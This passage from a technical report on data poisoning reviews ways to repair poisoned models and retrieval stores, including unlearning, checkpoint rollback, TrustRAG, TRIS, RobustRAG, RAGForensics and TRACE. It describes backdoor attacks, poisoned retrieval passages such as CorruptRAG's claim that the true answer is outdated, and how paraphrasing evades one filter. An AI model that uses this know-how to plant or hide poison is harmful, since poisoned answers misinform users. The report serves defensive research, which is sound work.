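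The simplest method is to continue training on the remaining clean data. It worked fairly well against a general attack on an image classifier, as the table shows. Each figure is accuracy on ordinary test images.

| Poisoned images | Before repair | After more clean training | Retrained without the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 81.67% | 87.71% | 89.24% |
| 1,000 | 77.20% | 87.57% | 89.24% |
| 1,250 | 69.62% | 86.69% | 89.24% |

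Clean training recovered 80–87% of the accuracy lost in the first and last of these cases. But it usually failed against targeted attacks, even when the model's ordinary accuracy was good.

Another method, gradient ascent, reverses the training steps for the poisoned examples. It reduced the effect of a targeted attack on an image classifier but not on a language model. When used against the general attack, it lowered the classifier's accuracy to chance.

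Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures. Poison moves a model's weights further than the same number of ordinary examples would, so undoing it takes more steps. It also moves the weights in directions that clean training hardly affects, which fits the gradient account of why backdoors persist. They tested both explanations only on simple linear models, where they could calculate the ideal repair exactly.

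Standard tests can make unlearning look more successful than it is. They typically check whether the model still fits the deleted examples unusually well. Pawelczyk and colleagues instead added random noise to some training examples, recorded the noise, and checked after unlearning whether the model's gradients still matched it. The gradients often did, even for methods that had passed the standard test.

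Results also depend on the attack and the amount of poison. *MUBox* (2025) compared unlearning methods on mislabelled images and backdoors, again with all the poison identified, and found that their success varied greatly. One method preserved ordinary accuracy with 2,500 mislabelled images but not with 5,000.

### Tracing a bad output to its source

Unlearning and retraining both require the developer to find the poison. If a model repeats a distinctive false claim, searching the training data for the claim's wording may be enough to find the poison. A backdoor that makes a model leak a password may leave no such phrase to search for.

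Influence functions estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular output. The calculation combines the gradients of the two:

influence ≈ (gradient of the output's loss) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the example's loss)

H is the same huge table of second derivatives that made general attacks difficult to calculate, so researchers approximate it. They then have to calculate a gradient for every training example they check, which could mean 155 million documents.

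The estimates can also miss poison that works as a group. A model trained on 250 poisoned documents would probably behave much the same with only 249, so each document may appear to have little influence.

*Delta-Influence* (2024) looks for poisoned training examples by estimating each example's influence on the model's prediction for one image, before and after altering that image. The original image is one that the model misclassified because of the poison, and the alteration is meant to break its connection with the poisoned examples. Their influence should then drop sharply, while that of most clean examples should change little. The developer can remove the examples with the largest drops and retrain the model. The method has worked on several attacks against image classifiers, including the gradient-matching attack of Geiping and colleagues, but those training sets are far smaller than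 the ones used for language models.

Once tracing has turned up a few poisoned documents, the developer can use provenance records to find and check everything else from the same websites or accounts.

### Retraining from a clean checkpoint

Developers regularly save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training. They can remove the effects of poison completely by going back to a checkpoint saved before the model trained on the poisoned data, then repeating the rest of the training without that data.

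How much training the developer must repeat depends on when the poison entered. If it was in the fine-tuning data, the developer can return to the pretrained model and repeat only the fine-tuning. If 250 poisoned documents were scattered at random through pretraining, the first would appear on average about 0.4% of the way through, so almost the whole run would have to be repeated. A checkpoint from 40% of the way through would have been trained on about 100 of them. That was too few to plant a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, so restarting from that checkpoint might be a reasonable compromise, but the developer would have to test the resulting model.

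Retraining also brings back any poison that the developer failed to find. According to *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), retraining can fail even when the developer has identified and removed 80% of the poisoned examples. If an attacker planted 2,500 documents, removing 80% would leave 500, twice as many as it took to create the gibberish backdoor.

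## Detecting and removing poison in retrieval stores

A poisoned passage can change an answer only if it enters the store, a search retrieves it, and the model relies on it. An operator can try to stop it at each of these steps, and can delete it afterwards without changing the model's weights.

Research on defences has concentrated on the stages after storage. Xu and colleagues classified 64 papers on attacks and 56 on defences. In 42 of the attack papers, the attacker's main step was to plant material before retrieval, but only four of the defence papers worked mainly on the contents of the store.

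### Controlling what enters

The simplest control is to restrict who can write to the store. If a company's support assistant answers questions about returns only from pages that the policy team can edit, a customer cannot change those answers by opening a ticket. The company can keep tickets in a separate collection that the assistant searches only for questions about past cases.

A system that collects web pages can accept only those from an allow-list of approved sites. This would have kept out the hot-dog ranking on Germain's personal website. It gives less protection when an approved site lets anyone post, as *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes of Wikipedia, social media and forums. A strict allow-list also excludes useful pages from small sites.

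Provenance records help the operator decide how far to trust a passage. The import program can record the passage's address, the account that last edited it, the time of import and a hash of the text. The system can then rank an official policy above a forum post that contradicts it. These details should come from the import program, because an attacker can write any author or date into the document itself.

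People can also review new documents before the system indexes them. If a company wiki gets 300 edits a day and each takes two minutes to check, review would take ten hours a day, so most companies would have to limit it to important pages. A reviewer would notice the random-looking passages that some attacks produce, but might approve a fluent false statement.

### Perplexity and duplicate checks

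A filter can check retrieved passages before they reach the model. A perplexity filter removes text that a language model predicts poorly, such as a jumble of words. Fluent false passages are harder to catch this way. Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TrustRAG*, found that the perplexities of poisoned and genuine passages overlapped considerably. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, cites a benchmark in which perplexity filtering had no effect on the rewritten version of CorruptRAG, the attack that presents the true answer as outdated. Rephrasing the user's question lowered that attack's success rate only from 88% to 83%.

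PoisonedRAG uses five passages per question that make the same false claim in different words, so a check for exact duplicates misses them. A filter can find them only by measuring how similar the passages are.

### Clustering similar passages: TrustRAG

Zhou and colleagues' defence, TrustRAG, has two stages. The first divides the retrieved passages into two clusters by their embeddings and checks whether either is suspiciously tight. It also compares the passages' wording, to avoid discarding a group of genuine passages because it contains one poisoned passage.

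In the second stage, the language model writes a passage about the question using only what it learned in training. It then compares this passage with the remaining retrieved ones, discards those that conflict or seem irrelevant, and answers from whichever source it rates as more reliable.

The table shows results on Natural Questions for a system that retrieves five passages. F1 combines the share of poisoned passages that the first stage catches with the share of the passages it removes that are poisoned. A perfect filter scores 100. The F1 and "genuine kept" figures are for one of the three embedding models tested, and the attack success rates are for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

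| Poisoned passages added | F1 | Genuine kept | Attack success, no defence | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 86.2% | 73% | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 84.9 | 89.0% | 93% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 94.3 | 91.5% | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| 4 | 92.6 | 92.0% | 98% | 19% | 1% |
| 5 | 97.5 | – | 98% | 6% | 2% |

Clustering rarely catches a single poisoned passage, because there is no other poisoned passage for it to resemble. The second stage is meant to catch these. Without the comparison of wording, the filter caught more single poisoned passages but discarded about half of the genuine ones.

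Even with that comparison, false alarms are common. In stores with no poison, the first stage discarded 12–33% of passages, depending on the dataset and the embedding model. The complete system still answered 82% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset correctly, compared with 71% for the undefended system without an attack, but it took roughly twice as long to run.

Much of this accuracy probably comes from the model's memory. With five poisoned passages added, the system still answered 83% of the questions correctly, although it had little or no genuine text to use. Llama could answer 70% of them without any documents. A model has no such memory of a company's private returns policy, so the second stage would probably protect a private store less well.

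Zhou and colleagues also tried poisoned passages that varied in meaning, reasoning and style. With a different language model, the attack succeeded at most 9% of the time, but they did not optimise the passages to get past the filter. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) warns that filters of this kind are fragile against attackers who optimise their passages to evade them. It also describes Confundo, an attack that trains a model to write poison that still works after a system reranks or paraphrases it.

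### Layered filters: TRIS

Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, combined three checks on the 50 passages that a search returns:

1. A second embedding model converts the passages again. The filter divides them into three clusters and keeps the largest.
2. A text comparison removes any passage whose opening closely repeats the user's question, as PoisonedRAG's black-box passages do.
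3. A language model answers the question from memory and checks each passage against that answer. It removes only strong contradictions and keeps any passage it cannot judge.

The default system uses the first two checks and runs the third only when their results differ. The table shows the system's results against the black-box version of PoisonedRAG, with 100 questions per dataset.

| Dataset | Attack success, no defence | With TRIS | Accuracy without attack | Under attack, no defence | Under attack, with TRIS |
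|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 67% | 3% | 76% | 33% | 74% |
| HotpotQA | 87% | 14% | 74% | 13% | 58% |
| MS-MARCO | 64% | 4% | 82% | 32% | 76% |

The second check provided nearly all of this protection. On Natural Questions, it alone reduced the attack success rate to 4%, compared with 33% for clustering alone.

An attacker who knows about the second check can evade it by paraphrasing the question. Paraphrasing hardly affects retrieval, since an average of 4.97 of the five poisoned passages still reached the top 50. The attack then succeeded 32% of the time on Natural Questions, compared with 45% without a defence. Using the third check on every question lowered the rate to 15% and raised accuracy from 43% to 61%, but added 16–19 seconds per question.

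In this test, the clustering itself removed an average of 17 passages per question, of which only about 2.5 were poisoned. It discarded roughly a third of the genuine passages and missed half of the poisoned ones.

TRIS also failed when the system retrieved only five passages, with attack success rates of 85–93%. Bin Munir and colleagues attribute this to having too few passages to cluster. Another likely reason is that poisoned passages could take all five places, and TRIS uses the unfiltered passages if it rejects them all.

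The researchers have not tested the filter against attackers who optimise their passages against its embedding model or thresholds. They also withdrew their claim that the filter outperforms a properly configured TrustRAG against paraphrased poison, after a 30-question test found no clear difference.

A low attack success rate can also hide harm done by the defence. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, found that defences can prevent some attacks but introduce the attacker's answer in others. They recommend comparing answers to the same questions with and without poison, and with and without the defence. They also distinguish answers that endorse the false claim from those that only mention it, and find that such scoring choices can change which defence ranks first.

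### Answering from each passage separately: RobustRAG

A defence can also let poisoned passages through but limit their influence. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) does this with RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, so a poisoned passage cannot affect the answers the model draws from the others.

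Suppose a system retrieves ten passages about a company's returns policy, and three of them are poisoned. The seven genuine passages give the answer "30 days" and the poisoned ones "90 days". In a simple vote, "30 days" wins by seven to three. The result is guaranteed, whatever the poisoned passages contain, if:

genuine votes for first place − genuine votes for second place > number of poisoned passages

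Here the genuine lead is seven, which is more than three. If two of the genuine passages were out of date and also said "90 days", the lead would fall to three (five minus two), and the vote could end in a five-all tie.

With six poisoned passages, only four genuine ones remain. Their lead can be at most four, so the guarantee fails, and "90 days" wins six to four. Five poisoned passages can force a tie, and Xiang and colleagues found that the share of questions with a guaranteed correct answer fell to zero with five.

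The guarantee therefore holds only if the search returns few poisoned passages. Xiang and colleagues consider this a reasonable assumption for web search, where an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results. It may not hold for a private store that accepts uploads, where an attacker might add ten poisoned passages as easily as three.

Votes are harder to count when answers are free text, because "30 days" and "about a month" mean the same thing. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear in enough answers, and has the model write a final answer from them. By default, if all ten passages produce an answer, a keyword needs to appear in only two. This threshold blocks a single poisoned passage, but three could get "90 days" among the accepted keywords. To prevent this, the operator would have to require at least four appearances, which could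 also exclude correct words that few genuine passages contain.

Xiang and colleagues' system, RobustRAG, could guarantee correct answers to 69–71% of multiple-choice questions and 26–38% of questions with short written answers when one of ten passages was poisoned. These figures are lower bounds that hold even if the attacker knows everything about the system. In tests with two actual attacks, the attacker's answer appeared at most 15% of the time. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as an ordinary system.

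The defense becomes less effective as the number of poisoned passages grows. When Zhou and colleagues tested it on Natural Questions with five retrieved passages, attacks succeeded 27% of the time with one poisoned passage, 63% with three and 83% with five.

RobustRAG also has difficulty with questions that require facts from several passages. If one passage names a company's founder and another gives the founder's birthplace, neither is enough on its own to answer "Where was the company's founder born?" In tests by Zhou and colleagues, RobustRAG lowered Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA from 71% to 54% when there was no attack. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones.

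### When the majority is wrong

Suppose a company shortens its returns period to 14 days and publishes one notice, while nine older pages still list 30 days. A majority vote would discard the only correct source. TRIS could also drop it by keeping the largest cluster, and TrustRAG instructs the model to favour the most consistent information.

The notice resembles a CorruptRAG passage, since both say that the other sources are out of date. The text alone may not show which is genuine, but provenance can if the import program recorded that the policy team wrote the notice.

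*GuardRAG* (2026), another defence based on clustering, may make the opposite error and remove genuine documents that agree closely enough to look like a coordinated attack.

Neither fact-checking nor voting stops stance poisoning, because the one-sided documents are all accurate and their agreement would help them win a vote. An operator has to look at the whole topic to notice the bias, for example by asking a fixed set of neutral questions every week and tracking how many answers favour each side. If the balance shifts, provenance records can show whether many of the documents came from a few new sources. According to Xu and colleagues, only two of the 56 defence papers dealt with attacks that aim for a broad effect across questions or records the attacker does not know in advance.

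### Comparing four designs

Korn tested whether a system's overall design affects how well it resists poison. All four designs used the same language model, GPT-5-mini, and a store of 2.68 million Wikipedia passages:

- The ordinary design retrieves ten passages and answers once.
- The agentic design lets the model run further searches before answering.
- The debate design gives each of ten passages to a separate copy of the model. The copies discuss their answers, and another copy writes the final one.
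- The recursive design gathers whole articles on the topic, typically about 2,600 passages, and has the model write code to search and compare them.

Korn added one poisoned passage for each of 921 questions, either a plain false statement or a CorruptRAG passage. The attack success rates cover only questions that the design answered correctly without poison and for which the poisoned passage was retrieved.

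| Design | Accuracy without poison | Attack success, plain false statement | Attack success, CorruptRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agentic | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |

The agentic design offers much of the benefit for a modest increase in time, with a median of 11.0 seconds per question compared with 6.4 for the ordinary design. The recursive design took 79.5 seconds. It may have done best because of its reasoning, or because the poison was one passage among thousands rather than one among ten, but the experiment cannot show which.

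The debate results are hard to interpret because the debate system failed to give a definite answer to 41.4% of questions even without poison. Korn reimplemented the design with a different language model from the original and suspects that the change contributed to these failures.

CorruptRAG's wording accounted for much of its success. On questions where both kinds of poison reached the model, CorruptRAG's success rate was 32.2 percentage points higher than the plain statement's in the ordinary system and 30.2 points higher in the agentic one. When the agentic system gave a wrong answer, it repeated phrases typical of the attack, such as "outdated", 63% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary system. More searching made the agentic system less vulnerable to poisoning, but no better at rejecting a source that dismissed all the others.

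These rates may not hold against an attacker who knows a system's design, since Korn's poison was not tailored to any of the systems tested. The test also included only questions for which an ordinary search found a correct passage, so every system had genuine evidence as well as the poison.

### Tracing a wrong answer

When a user reports a wrong answer, the operator has to find the passages responsible. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAGForensics, a method for finding them. It repeats the search for the user's question and asks a language model whether each passage returned leads to the wrong answer. It sets aside the passages that do and searches again, until the search returns only passages judged harmless.

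Suppose an attacker has planted seven passages containing "90 days" and the system retrieves five at a time. The first search returns five poisoned passages. After RAGForensics removes them, the second search returns the other two along with three genuine ones. After those two are removed, the third search returns five genuine passages, and the process stops. An operator who deleted only the five passages behind the original answer would have left two poisoned passages in the store.

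RAGForensics needs access to the stored text but not to the language model's weights. It checks only passages close to the reported question, rather than millions of others. A reported error may also come from the language model's faulty knowledge, so RAGForensics includes a way to distinguish such cases from poisoning.

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a method for detecting poison before anyone reports an error. For each retrieved passage, TRACE uses gradients to measure how strongly each token affects the probability that the model will begin its reply with "Yes, the answer is:". If the same influential words recur in several passages, it runs a second check and may raise an alarm. The recurring words often include the attacker's answer, which the operator can search for in the rest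 of the store.

At a balanced setting, TRACE flagged 88% of poisoned searches and 13% of clean ones. The false alarm rate was higher, at 39%, when at least three genuine passages supported the right answer, though this test used only 17 questions. Because TRACE relies on repetition, it would probably miss an attack that uses a single passage. It also needs access to the model's weights.

Chen and colleagues also ran their own version of RAGForensics on the same attacks. It detected 85–99% of them and took 5–17 seconds per question. TRACE detected 95–100% in 1–9 seconds, but at a more sensitive setting that would raise more false alarms on clean searches. The tools can work together, with TRACE screening answers as the system produces them and RAGForensics finding the remaining poisoned passages after an attack.

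### Cleaning up

Copies, saved answers and summaries may still contain the false claim after the traced passages are deleted. The table gives a practical order for removing these remnants and the records each step requires.

| Step | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Block the account or source that supplied the poison | The origin of each passage |
| Delete the source document, its passages and their embeddings | Which passages came from which document |
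| Find and delete copies and paraphrases | The text of the poisoned passages |
| Clear saved answers and agent memories based on them | Which passages and memories the system used for each answer or new memory |
| Rebuild affected summaries and knowledge graphs | Which documents contributed to each summary or relation |
| Retest the affected questions | Past questions, answers and retrieved passages |

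The operator has to block the source first, because the next import could otherwise bring the poison back. The operator can find paraphrases by using the poisoned passage as a search query, and also has to trace any later memories that an agent wrote from a false one.

The operator should retest with the reported question and rephrased versions of it, with saved answers switched off. The operator should also check that the search now finds the correct policy. If the attacker overwrote the only page that stated it, deleting that page would leave the model with no source for the answer, so the operator should restore the earlier version. A list of deleted items and their hashes lets the operator remove the poison again after restoring an old backup.

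Removing poison from a retrieval store is usually much quicker than repairing a model. A deletion can take effect at the next search, and the operator can confirm it by checking which passages the system retrieves. Rebuilding summaries takes longer but doesn't require another training run, unless the poison has also reached the weights of the embedding model or the language model.

The speed of cleanup depends on what the system recorded before the attack. For every answer, it should log the question, the passages and memories it used, their versions, and whether the answer came from a cache. With these logs, a company can look up a poisoned passage, such as a false returns policy, and find every customer who may have received it. Without them, the company can rerun likely questions but cannot tell whom it misinformed. The logs also contain users' private questions, so the company has to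 restrict who can read them and decide how long to keep them.
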